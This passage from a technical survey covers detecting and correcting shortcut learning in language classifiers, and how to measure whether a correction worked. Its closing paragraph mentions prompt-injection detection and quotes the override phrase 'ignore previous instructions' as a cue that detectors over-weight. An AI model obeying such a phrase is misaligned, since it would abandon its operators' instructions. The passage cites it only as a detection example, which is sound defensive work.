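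The ablation removed nearly all of the "bad" name's influence but left a substantial part of the "good" name's. The 6-point average drop combines a drop of only 0.8 points on positive reviews with the "bad" name and one of 11.3 points on negative reviews with the "good" name. The "good" name also still raises accuracy on positive reviews, from 82.2% to 89.4%.

### Whether other components compensate

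Eshuijs and colleagues note that later heads can compensate for such ablations, citing a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues that calls this self-repair. If a developer ablates a head that normally pushes the prediction towards "negative", a later head may push harder in the same direction. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that more complicated cases may require more targeted changes, such as editing the model's weights.

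For the actor names, the accuracies partly address this worry. Eshuijs and colleagues measured them with the heads switched off, so the remaining 6 points include any compensation. Few components could have compensated, because the most important heads were in the last two layers and only later components can react to an ablation. If a shortcut depended on earlier layers, far more of the network could compensate.

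Compensation can also make the shortcut harder to find. If a developer ablates one head and another takes over, accuracy hardly changes, and the first head looks unimportant. Path patching reduces this problem because it can measure a head's direct effect on the output while holding the other components fixed.

A shortcut may also be spread across too many components to remove cleanly. Eshuijs and colleagues found that when the planted names were rarer in the training data, more components helped process them, and the most important attention head differed little in its response to planted and neutral names. A weak shortcut may therefore be harder to remove than a strong one, even though it does less damage.

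Further training could rebuild what an ablation removed. The retraining step in SHIFT is a test of this because it used data in which gender still predicted every label, and worst-group accuracy rose. But that step changed only the last layer. If a developer trained the whole network on the same data, the earlier layers could learn to represent gender in a new way that the ablated features do not cover.

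## Whether a shortcut can be found when nobody knows what it is

Most of the corrections described so far need someone to name the shortcut. A person has to write the rule, list the values for the counterfactual edits or label the groups for last-layer retraining. To name a shortcut, a developer must find out which features the model uses and decide which it should not use. Changing the input and checking whether the prediction changes can show which features a model uses. Deciding which it should not use is harder, because the training data may not contain the answer.

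### Why the training data cannot settle it

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, demonstrate this with images of a handwritten 0 or 1 in red or green. The label is also 0 or 1, and both the shape and the colour predict it imperfectly:

| What matches the label | Share of the images |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

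The shape therefore matches the label in 75% of the images and the colour in 85%. Two different causal models can produce exactly these proportions. In one, the shape determines the label, apart from some random errors, and the colour follows from the label. In the other, the colour determines the label and the shape follows from it. Suppose that the images come from two sources of equal size:

| Causal model | Feature | Matches in source 1 | Matches in source 2 | Matches overall |
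|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape determines the label | Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| | Colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Colour determines the label | Shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| | Colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Anyone who knows the source of each image can see which feature is stable. Once the sources are mixed, the two datasets are identical, so a training method given only images and labels cannot tell them apart. If it learns to use the shape, it will be right under one causal model and wrong under the other. Lin and colleagues prove that for any such mixed dataset, there is another causal model that produces the same data but in which some of the shortcut features are stable.

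They also built both versions and tested several training methods on new images in which the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time:

| Training method | Accuracy if shape is stable | Accuracy if colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| More weight on examples that a biased model gets wrong | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Sources guessed from a first model's errors | 67.2% | 17.8% |
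| Sources known | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Stable feature only | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Guessing the sources worked about as well as knowing them when the shape was stable, but failed badly when the colour was stable. The method assumes that the first model relies mainly on the shortcut. AFR and InterpoLL make a similar assumption by treating a model's errors as signs of a shortcut. Shortcut Guardrail assumes that no single token should matter much. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, many automatic detection methods assume that shortcuts are easier to learn than relevant features and that some examples lack the shortcut. These assumptions are often reasonable, but the training data cannot confirm them.

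Lin and colleagues propose dividing the examples into groups using details that often come with the data, such as the date or place of collection. Their method searches for the division in which separate classifiers for each group most outperform a shared one, because a large gap suggests that the shared classifier relies on a feature whose link to the label changes between groups. For text, the website or year of publication could work if the shortcut varies with it.

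People can also use general knowledge to identify a shortcut. They know without a second dataset that a director's name does not make a review positive. The proof therefore does not rule out people identifying shortcuts, as long as something brings the right feature to their attention.

### Whether attributions rank a planted shortcut first

Supporters of explanations expect attributions to find unknown shortcuts. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by planting shortcuts, so they knew which tokens an attribution method should rank highest. They added two new tokens, #0 and #1, to the vocabulary and inserted them into copies of real texts in three ways. In the single-token shortcut, #0 or #1 alone determined the label. In the token-in-context shortcut, #0 or #1 determined the label only if another special token was also present. In the ordered-pair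 shortcut, both tokens appeared, and whichever came first determined the label.

The copies made each dataset 20% larger. Models trained on the enlarged datasets scored at least 99.7% on test texts where only the planted tokens predicted the label, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The planted tokens must therefore have determined the predictions.

The table shows results for short sentences from film reviews. Precision is the share of the planted tokens that a method ranked at the top, counting only the top token for a single-token shortcut and the top two for the others. The LSTM is an older type of network that processes text in sequence.

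| Attribution method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: pair | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME with 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

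For BERT, gradient length worked best for every type of shortcut. For the LSTM, integrated gradients worked best for the token in context, and gradient times input worked best for the ordered pair. A developer who tested methods only on single tokens could easily pick the wrong one, because gradient times input found all the single-token shortcuts in the LSTM but far fewer of those that depended on a token in context.

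Small details of a method also affected the results. A gradient gives each token a vector of many numbers. Scoring tokens by the length of this vector had a precision of 0.99 on single-token shortcuts in BERT, but averaging the numbers had a precision of only about 0.4, probably because positive and negative values cancel out. In one real sentence, gradient length ranked the name "eastwood" as the most important token, while gradient times input and LIME ranked it last. A developer who suspected a shortcut based on names would not know which ranking to trust.

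The test was also easier than a real search because every test text contained the shortcut and the planted tokens always indicated the right label. In the actor-name experiment with GPT-2, the planted names occurred in only about 0.3% of the training reviews. Someone who inspected the attributions for 100 random reviews would have a 74% chance of seeing no planted name. Head-based token attribution separated those names from neutral ones, but the researchers already knew which names to compare.

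Bastings and colleagues limited the test to shortcuts made of particular words, because a reader could hardly infer a more abstract rule from a dozen highlighted words. In natural language inference, for example, an attribution method could highlight every word that two sentences share without making it obvious that the overlap is the shortcut.

### Whether people notice a shortcut they were not told about

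Even a correct explanation helps only if someone recognises the shortcut in it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) is the main study of this problem. All of its evidence is on images, specifically X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The researchers planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the planted signal if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of the predictions to that class.

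They first compared attributions with the planted signal's true location, using a similarity score on which about 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate. Four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the tag on hand X-rays, but between 0.13 and 0.21 for the blur. The methods also produced false alarms, scoring between 0.46 and 0.61 when a normal model that ignored the tag received an image with one.

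The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. Only some participants knew about the possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Model with shortcut, not told | Model with shortcut, told |
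|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led uninformed participants to reject the model with a shortcut. Among informed participants, only those shown how important named concepts were to the model rejected it. Someone must choose those concepts beforehand, so the method can reveal reliance on a hospital tag only if someone thinks to test for tags.

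The explanations may have been of some use. Uninformed participants who saw highlighted pixels or concepts rated the model with a shortcut 3 and the normal model 4. But a one-point difference is hard to interpret, since informed participants who saw no explanation preferred the model with the shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown and, in contrast to Adebayo and colleagues, argues that some may be effective. Even if an explanation contains the necessary information, people can still overlook it.

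It is unclear how far these results apply to text. A name in a review may be easier to recognise as irrelevant than a patch of highlighted pixels. Sentence length and word overlap are more like the blurred background, because they have no single location that an attribution could highlight. SHIFT avoids part of the problem by giving people a list of internal features to judge, but the researchers who tested it already knew about the gender shortcut because they had planted it.

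### Programs that search whole datasets

Instead of having people read explanations one by one, a program can combine evidence from many texts and show them a short list. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, do this in three steps. The first finds words that matter to a BERT classifier, using the attention that its final layer pays to each word. Rare words can get high scores by accident, so the method reduces them:

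adjusted score = log(importance) − λ / log(1 + number of occurrences).

With λ = 8, a word that occurs once loses 11.5 points, while one that occurs 1,000 times loses only 1.2.

The next step compares the scores on two datasets for the same task. "Great" should matter in reviews of both films and restaurants, while "Spielberg" should matter only for films. Lin and colleagues showed that mixed data lacks this kind of information about sources. However, the comparison also flags words such as "delicious", which are good evidence only in restaurant reviews. The last step therefore replaces each suspected word with synonyms. If replacing "bread" with "loaf" changes the predicted sentiment of a review, the classifier was probably relying on the word rather than its meaning.

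Three crowd workers judged whether each of the top 50 words really determined the sentiment. Words they judged not to counted as shortcuts. The workers agreed well, with a correlation of 0.72.

| Dataset | Shortcuts after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurant and business reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen product reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

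These percentages show that people considered the words irrelevant, but they don't show that the words caused many errors. Wang and colleagues also hid the identified words in kitchen reviews that the classifier had got wrong, which corrected at most 0.24% of these errors. Words such as "utensils" may have attracted attention without often deciding the prediction.

A test on biographies of surgeons and other physicians is more convincing because it had a known answer. The training data contained few female surgeons and few male physicians, and there was an existing list of 12 gendered words that a classifier should ignore. Six of the method's top ten words were on the list, and its top 50 included nine of the 12. The method would do worse if the same shortcut occurred in both datasets. As Ravuru and Srivastava point out, this is common when datasets share an annotation procedure.

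### Rules tested in new contexts

A shortcut may also consist of several words. *DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) searches for such phrases. It collects frequent word sequences from the training data and keeps those that often occur with one of the model's predictions. It then inserts each sequence into other texts about which the model is undecided. If the model predicts "negative" for most of these texts when "because he's" is inserted, DISCO reports the rule "because he's → negative".

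On film reviews, this reduced 350 frequent sequences to 154 rules, and on single review sentences it reduced 125 to 17. The contexts are often ungrammatical, as in "but n't most part he makes sure the salton sea works". The model may react differently to such text than to normal sentences, so the test is weaker evidence than a careful counterfactual edit.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the program could find known shortcuts by planting phrases of about four words, such as "ten nine eight seven". The phrases occurred in 20% or 80% of the training texts, and 60% or 90% of those texts had the same label. In the strongest setting, the program found the planted phrases in three of the four datasets but not in the fourth, which consisted of single sentences. Even 20% is far above the 0.3% in the actor-name experiment, so these results are weak evidence of how well the program finds rare shortcuts.

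The program reports what the model uses, and people must decide whether that is wrong. Four machine learning developers independently judged the rules found in models without planted phrases. Zhang and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 1 for a reading comprehension dataset, where many rules were obvious nonsense, and at least 0.54 for two of the three models on a climate dataset. For the LSTM on the single review sentences, it was −0.041, no better than chance.

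The disagreement came mainly from very short rules such as "n't → negative". Negative reviews probably contain more negations, but "I couldn't stop laughing" is praise. Whether "n't" is weak evidence or a shortcut depends on how much one expects the model to understand. Better detection would not resolve this disagreement, because the developers already knew what the rule was.

### Candidates proposed by language models

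Ravuru and Srivastava use a language model to make the first guess at what the shortcut is. The model reads small batches of texts without their labels, proposes patterns that seem irrelevant to the task, and writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false. For instance, a program might check whether the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise. These programs cover many shortcuts that a list of important words would miss.

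The later checks eliminate most proposals. For MultiNLI, the model produced 625 candidates, and removing duplicates and faulty programs left 172. Statistical tests on two separate parts of the data and then a ranking reduced these to ten. The last check is the counterfactual edit described at the start of this report, and a second language model confirms that the meaning has not changed. When people checked 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the right label.

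The ten patterns included three versions of word overlap, negation in the hypothesis and the length of the hypothesis. These are well-known faults of the dataset that researchers had described in papers years before. The language model's training data probably included such papers, so finding these patterns again is weaker evidence than finding a new one would be.

On CivilComments, the method found words for six of the eight groups that human annotators had labelled, missing only "male" and "female". The ten single words with the strongest statistical link to the label were all insults and covered none of the groups. Ravuru and Srivastava then used different lists of patterns to balance the data for last-layer retraining of BERT:

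| Source of the patterns | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| Single words chosen by statistics | 64.8% | 90.4% |
| The same words after the statistical tests | 68.2% | 90.5% |
| Language model's proposals without tests | 65.1% | 89.7% |
| Proposals after all the tests | 71.8% | 91.0% |

The language model's ideas were therefore useful mainly when combined with the tests. The full procedure's advantage also depended on the training method used for the correction. With another method, the full procedure gave a worst-group accuracy of 66.0%, compared with 69.3% for single words.

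An automatic test that edits text can show that a model's prediction depends on a pattern, but not whether it should. On CivilComments, the pattern with the largest effect was the presence of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing it lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 percentage points, and the procedure classed it as a shortcut. But insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic, so most people would call them core content.

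The procedure gave a more sensible result for sentiment. Words such as "excellent" and "terrible" passed the statistical tests, but rewriting reviews without them changed the predictions by less than one point on average, so the procedure identified no shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava note that their edits cannot keep everything else the same. This may explain why the results for sentiment and toxicity differ, since a rewritten review can express the same opinion in other words, while a comment without its insults may no longer be toxic.

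The procedure can find only shortcuts that a short program can express, so it misses ones such as topic or writing style. Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to data on which AI assistant answers people prefer, and found that these preferences were linked to length, formatting and apologetic refusals. On one part of the data, none of 95 candidates passed. That part may have no shortcuts, or only ones that the programs could not express.

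### A trial that could settle the matter

Blind trials with planted shortcuts would show which of these methods work. One team would train the models and plant the shortcuts, and another would search for them without knowing what kind they were or whether a given model had one. Counting false alarms requires including models without a planted shortcut. Some participants should work without explanations, as in the study by Adebayo and colleagues. If explanations raised the share of people who found the shortcut from 20% to 50%, about 40 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

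The shortcuts should include single words, phrases, word overlap, writing style and a user's stated opinion, each at several frequencies. Using new shortcuts would also prevent a language model from succeeding by remembering published ones. Such a trial could partly follow *Searching for What Matters* (2026), which plants hypotheses of different mathematical forms in artificial datasets, has a language-model agent search for them, and sorts the 172 that the agent missed by type of failure. A similar breakdown for text classifiers would show which kinds of shortcut each method misses.

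A drawback of planted shortcuts is that the people who plant them have already decided that they are irrelevant. A trial should therefore also include features whose relevance is disputable, such as "n't" in a review or an insult in a comment. Before anyone corrects the model, researchers should record whether experts in the task agree on whether these features are relevant.

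## How to tell whether a correction has worked

Even when everyone agrees on which feature is the shortcut, a better score after a correction does not prove that the model relies on it less. The classifier in the earlier example scored "paralegal" as c + 2.94g, where c is the log-odds given the person's work and g is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man. A positive score means "paralegal", so the classifier wrongly labels a male paralegal with c = 1.39 an attorney. Each of the three changes in this table would correct that error:

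| Score | Man | Woman with the same career |
|---|---|---|
| c + 2.94g (original) | −1.55 | 4.33 |
| c | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 3c + 2.94g | 1.23 | 7.11 |
| c − 2.94g | 4.33 | −1.55 |

Only the score c ignores gender. With 3c + 2.94g, the classifier relies more on the person's work, but the gap between the man and the woman is as large as before. With c − 2.94g, it has learned the opposite shortcut and now misclassifies the woman.

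*Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) defines success for linear models as zero weight on the shortcut features and the right weights on the relevant ones. These goals can conflict. A penalty on squared weights shrinks the shortcut's weight but can also shrink those of relevant features. A penalty on absolute weights can shift all the weight to the shortcut if it is perfectly correlated with a relevant feature. Developers can't simply read off such weights in a large network, so they have to infer its reliance on a shortcut from its behaviour.

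### Balanced and reversed tests

The most common evidence that a correction has worked is accuracy on a shifted test, but the result depends on the kind of shift. The next table illustrates this with invented accuracies. A shortcut based on gender gives the correct label for female paralegals and male attorneys, who make up 95% of the in-distribution test, 50% of the balanced test and 5% of the reversed test.

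| Classifier | Gender fits the label | Gender conflicts with it | In-distribution | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 98% | 22% | 94.2% | 60% | 25.8% |
| Partly corrected | 98% | 40% | 95.1% | 69% | 42.9% |
| No shortcut | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Opposite shortcut | 40% | 98% | 42.9% | 69% | 95.1% |

The classifier with the opposite shortcut looks best if only the reversed test is used. The balanced test shows that it is flawed, but it scores 69% there, the same as the partly corrected classifier, so a developer using only that test would not know whether to strengthen or weaken the correction. The developer can tell by running both tests. A classifier that ignores gender should score about the same on both, provided the groups are equally difficult.

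Researchers have run into this problem with VQA-CP, a benchmark that tests whether models can answer questions about photographs without relying on the wording of the question. Its test set roughly inverts the training frequencies, so if "yes" was the usual answer to questions with a certain opening in training, "no" is more common in the test. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, exploited this with a program that doesn't use the image. It picks answers at random, giving more weight to those that were rare in training for questions with the same opening words. The table gives accuracy on yes/no questions.

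| Method | In-distribution | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses at the training frequencies | 70.1% | 25.9% |
| Random guesses at inverted frequencies | 55.4% | 83.3% |
| Ordinary trained model | 79.5% | 43.0% |
| The same model with its top answer ruled out | 44.1% | 82.4% |

The inverted guesses beat every published method in the comparison, the best of which scored 72.8%. They also lowered accuracy on in-distribution data, but most researchers had missed this loss because they retrained their models on a more balanced dataset before measuring it. After such retraining, the loss was only 1.5 points, with inverted guessing at 64.1% and ordinary guessing at 65.6%. Teney and colleagues therefore recommend testing the same trained model on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data.

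### Worst-group accuracy and the choice of benchmark

Worst-group accuracy detects reliance on a shortcut in either direction, since a model that has learned the opposite shortcut also does poorly on some group. But it is noisy, because the worst group is often the smallest. If a classifier's true accuracy on a group is 60% and the test contains 50 examples from that group, the measured accuracy will usually fall between 46% and 74%. The measure also covers only labelled groups, so a second, unknown shortcut can go unnoticed.

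A group can also do badly because its examples are hard. To separate the two causes, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compare an ordinary model with one trained to give small groups more weight:

K = log [P(correct labels in the worst group | reweighted model) / P(correct labels in the worst group | ordinary model)].

A high K means that discouraging the shortcut helps the worst group a lot. For BERT, K was 1.00 on CivilComments but −0.15 on MultiNLI, where reweighting did not help by this measure.

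Bell and colleagues set three conditions for a useful benchmark. Ordinary training should produce unequal accuracy across groups, different correction methods should get different scores, and benchmarks with a similar K should rank the methods similarly. MultiNLI met the first two but not the third. Benchmarks can rank the same method very differently. Last-layer retraining was the best of 22 methods on the bird photographs but the second worst on another image benchmark.

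This weakens the evidence from MultiNLI's negation groups, which many studies of further training rely on. However, the assessment of MultiNLI is uncertain, because nearly all the other benchmarks used images, and Bell and colleagues acknowledge that K is not comparable between image and text models.

### How often counterfactual edits change the prediction

A more direct measure is the flip rate, the share of inputs for which a counterfactual edit changes the predicted label. This is an invariance test, in which the edit should not affect the prediction. Suppose that swapping the gender in 1,000 biographies changes 350 predictions before a correction and 120 after it, so the flip rate falls from 35% to 12%. If rewording the biographies without changing the gender also flips 4% of predictions, part of the remaining 12% probably comes from the change in wording rather than the change in gender.

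A classifier that always answers "attorney" has a flip rate of zero, so a low flip rate does not show that a classifier works well. The flip rate can also fall while the effect of gender stays the same. For example, changing the score from c + 2.94g to 3c + 2.94g narrows the range of c in which gender decides the prediction from ±2.94 to ±0.98, but swapping the gender still changes the score by 5.88. Developers should therefore also report the average change in log-odds.

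The edits used in the test also have to be independent of the correction. Matton and colleagues average predictions over edited versions of each text. If a developer tests this method with the same editor and equal weights, a biography and its gender-swapped copy produce the same edited versions and therefore the same average prediction, so the flip rate is zero by construction. Any signs of gender that the editor misses would remain in both the correction and the test.

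Ravuru and Srivastava use a check that requires no editing of texts. They select real texts that contain the shortcut feature but do not have the label that usually goes with it, count how often the model predicts that label anyway, and compare this rate with the rate among texts without the feature. For example, a model might predict "contradiction" for 18% of the sentence pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, and for 8% of a control group without negation.

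The two groups of texts may differ in other ways, so this works better as a first check than as proof. Ravuru and Srivastava also use a one-sided test, which detects only a raised rate. That makes sense for finding shortcuts, but if a correction lowered the rate from 18% to 3%, well below the control group's, the test would miss the opposite shortcut. A two-sided test would be better for judging corrections.

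### Ranking and calibration

Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the threshold between the labels, but it does depend on which examples are compared. In the simplest case, a gender shortcut adds the same amount to every woman's score and subtracts it from every man's. This does not change the ranking within either gender, so AUROC calculated separately for each gender would miss the shortcut completely. AUROC calculated for everyone together on a shifted test would reveal it.

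Good calibration on in-distribution data is no evidence that the shortcut is gone. A model is well calibrated when its probabilities match actual frequencies. The best possible predictor on the training distribution makes full use of gender and is perfectly calibrated there, even for men and women separately. Calibration therefore also needs to be tested on shifted data, where averaging over edits with equal weights can give poorly calibrated predictions.

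### The share of lost accuracy recovered

A gain of ten points is impressive if only 12 were possible, but less so if 40 were. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain that one could reasonably expect:

recovered share = (corrected − biased) / (oracle − biased).

The recovered share is the fraction of the accuracy gap between the biased classifier and an oracle that the correction closes, measured on a balanced test. The oracle is a classifier trained directly on the intended task without the shortcut. If the biased classifier scores 60%, the corrected one 78% and the oracle 90%, the recovered share is (78 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.6. A score of 0 means no improvement, and a negative score means the correction lowered accuracy. The score exceeds 1 if the corrected classifier beats the oracle.

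The formula is unreliable when the oracle scores only slightly higher than the uncorrected model. If the oracle scores 62%, a change from 60% to 61% gives a share of 0.5, but a one-point gain could easily be chance. The formula also misses any problem that the balanced test misses. The classifier with the opposite shortcut in the earlier table would get (69 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.3, which could be mistaken for modest progress.

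The recovered share also depends on which accuracy measure the formula uses. For SHIFT's ablation of features in Pythia-70M, the share is 0.86 with overall accuracy and 0.76 with worst-group accuracy. Developers should report the three accuracies along with the share, because readers can't work them out from the share alone.

### When the shortcut feature becomes easier to detect inside the model

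A model may stop using a shortcut in its predictions while still representing the shortcut feature internally. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) tested this on BERT by comparing ordinary training with several methods that use a weak model to reduce the influence of examples that a shortcut can solve. They then trained a linear probe to detect from BERT's representation whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise.

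Their main measure, compression, compares how many bits it takes to transmit the probe's target answers with and without the representation. If 1,000 yes/no answers take 1,000 bits without it and 250 with it, compression is 4. Higher values mean the probe can extract the feature more easily.

After ordinary training on MNLI, BERT got 38.9% of the HANS pairs with misleading overlap right, and compression was 3.2. One of the most successful corrections raised accuracy on these pairs to 74.0%, but it also raised compression to 4.9. This means the correction made the predictions less biased but made the overlap easier to detect. Making one of the methods stronger raised compression further.

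Mendelson and Belinkov examined seven combinations of dataset and shortcut. In all but one, negation in MNLI, the methods that most improved accuracy on shifted data also tended to make the shortcut feature easiest to extract. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models. On SNLI, an older inference dataset, two methods did not follow the pattern. They improved accuracy on examples with misleading overlap while slightly lowering compression, the measure of how easily the feature can be extracted.

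This does little harm to someone who only uses the predictions. Detecting overlap might help if the model learns to check the word order more carefully in those pairs. Mendelson and Belinkov also say that the increase is not necessarily bad. The increase is more worrying if someone reuses the representations, because a new last layer trained on biased data could easily pick up the shortcut again. If the feature is gender, the user may also want to keep information about gender out of the representations.

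A probe alone cannot show whether the model uses what the probe finds. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) argues that removing bias from a representation helps only if that representation causally affects the model's behaviour. In the small language model it examines, gender information was concentrated in the first representation of each word, and changing it there affected bias in later tasks. A developer who finds a shortcut feature with a probe should likewise change the feature and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

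### An audit of the benchmark for sparse autoencoders

Karvonen and colleagues also use the recovered share to grade sparse autoencoders, the dictionaries of features that SHIFT depends on. Their spurious-correlation-removal benchmark automates SHIFT by using a probe for the shortcut feature, such as gender, to select the most relevant autoencoder features, rather than having a person judge them. It then sets a fixed number of these features to zero and calculates the recovered share on balanced data. A good autoencoder should represent gender in a few separate features, so removing them should restore much of the accuracy.

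*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested this score in three ways. The first test measured noise by grading the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. With ten features removed, the average score was 0.174, and two autoencoders' scores would have to differ by about 0.031 for a single comparison to reliably tell them apart. With 500 removed, the average was 0.351 and the necessary difference was 0.086.

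Chanin then tested whether autoencoders that recover the true features more closely also get higher benchmark scores. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so this test used artificial data built from 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on the data and measured how closely their features matched the true ones. The rank correlation between this match and the benchmark score was 0.65 with ten features removed, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500. Even with ten removed, an autoencoder made from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

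The third test followed four autoencoders through their training on a real language model. A useful score should rise as an autoencoder improves. The scores fell during training when 500 features were removed, and they fell for two of the four autoencoders when ten were removed.

Chanin advises against using the benchmark. The evidence against it is clearest when many features are removed, perhaps because a better autoencoder represents gender with only a few features, so removing 500 also destroys core content. Karvonen and colleagues removed 20 features for their main results and considered 500 too many for people to review. The results are more mixed with ten features removed, where the correlation between benchmark score and autoencoder quality ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across three variants of the artificial data, though each variant had only five trained autoencoders.

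The audit concerns the use of the score to grade autoencoders. A developer can still use the formula to measure how much accuracy a correction recovered for a particular classifier, because the classifier's accuracy on balanced data is what matters in that case.

### Tuning a correction on the test that judges it

Most corrections have settings, such as their strength or the number of features to remove. A developer who picks the settings that score best on a shifted test and then reports that score will overstate how well the correction works, partly because the best score owes something to luck. Suppose that 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 60% on a group with 50 test examples. If their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 73% on average. In practice the inflation is smaller, because the settings are all tested on the same examples and so their errors overlap.

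A larger test set would reduce this problem, but the developer could still tune towards the wrong target. Suppose a correction of strength k changes the score from c + 2.94g to c + (1 − k) × 2.94g. Setting k to 1 removes the shortcut. But on a test that exactly reverses the training proportions, the best possible score is c − 2.94g, so tuning would lead to k = 2.

VQA-CP had no official validation set, and most researchers tuned their methods on its test set. Teney and colleagues demonstrated the effect of this tuning with a simple correction that penalises the model for giving the right answer when the question is paired with a random image. The table shows accuracy at three strengths of the penalty. Open questions are those whose answer is not yes, no or a number.

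| Strength | In-distribution, all questions | Shifted, all questions | Shifted, yes/no | Shifted, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.7% | 38.8% | 43.0% | 44.0% |
| 5 | 59.3% | 51.2% | 75.1% | 46.0% |
| 12 | 54.2% | 55.4% | 83.9% | 44.2% |

Tuning on overall shifted accuracy would favour a strength of 12, but the gain over 5 comes entirely from yes/no and number questions, where inverted guessing also does well. Accuracy falls on open questions and drops by five points in-distribution.

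Developers should choose settings on shifted data separate from the final test, preferably with a different strength of association between the shortcut and the label. If they have no such data, held-out training data can help with settings such as when to stop training, but it is a poor guide to how strong the correction should be, because in-distribution accuracy is often highest with no correction.

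### A minimum set of measurements

For a known shortcut, a developer should make at least these measurements on the same model before and after the correction:

| Measurement | Reason |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and number of examples for each group | An average can hide a failing group, and a small group can improve by chance. |
| Accuracy on in-distribution, balanced and reversed tests | The differences between them reveal remaining reliance, an opposite shortcut and the cost where the association still holds. |
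| Flip rate and change in log-odds under independent edits, with neutral edits as a control | Accuracy can rise because the model got better at the task while using the shortcut as much as before. |
| AUROC and calibration on a shifted test | A user may need a good ranking, reliable probabilities or both. |
| Accuracy of an oracle on the balanced test | Without it, nobody can tell how much improvement was possible. |
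| Results from several runs on a final test that played no part in tuning | A single run, or the best of many settings, may owe its score to luck. |

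## How to detect what else a correction has changed

A correction can remove a shortcut and still make the model worse at something else. Such a change is a side effect, meaning any change in behaviour that the correction was not meant to make. The simplest sign of one is a regression, an input that the model got right before the correction and gets wrong after it. Side effects fall into four kinds, and each requires different test inputs:

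| Side effect | Example | Inputs that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on ordinary inputs | A classifier misjudges reviews that it used to get right. | Everyday inputs, compared one by one before and after |
| Over-correction | A model that no longer follows the user's opinion also disregards evidence from the user. | Inputs where the shortcut feature is legitimate evidence |
| Greater reliance on another shortcut | A model stops using word overlap and lets negation words decide instead. | Inputs where other shortcuts mislead |
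| Damage to unrelated abilities | A chatbot edited to remove a stereotype gets worse at arithmetic. | Tests of general abilities |

Some loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs is unavoidable, since the shortcut often helped there. In one of Alavi's experiments, a network learned to tell cats from dogs in images with four planted shortcuts, where using the animals alone gave an accuracy of only about 73%. Removing the last shortcuts lowered accuracy on some groups of images by 8.5 points, because the network had been labelling these images correctly from the shortcuts and had never recognised the animals in them.

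Other regressions can't be explained this way. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) found them throughout GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, whenever a new model version replaced an old one. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) reports the same for recent open-weight models. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125 problems, and the new ones failed on 10 to 17 of those. A correction usually changes a model far less than a version update does, so it should cause fewer regressions.

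### When the shortcut feature is also evidence

Over-correction happens when a feature is misleading in some inputs and informative in others. One example is the detection of prompt injections, which are texts that try to make a language model abandon its instructions, often with a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions". Detectors tend to flag any text that contains "ignore", including a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning. But the word is more common in attacks, so a good detector should still give it some weight.

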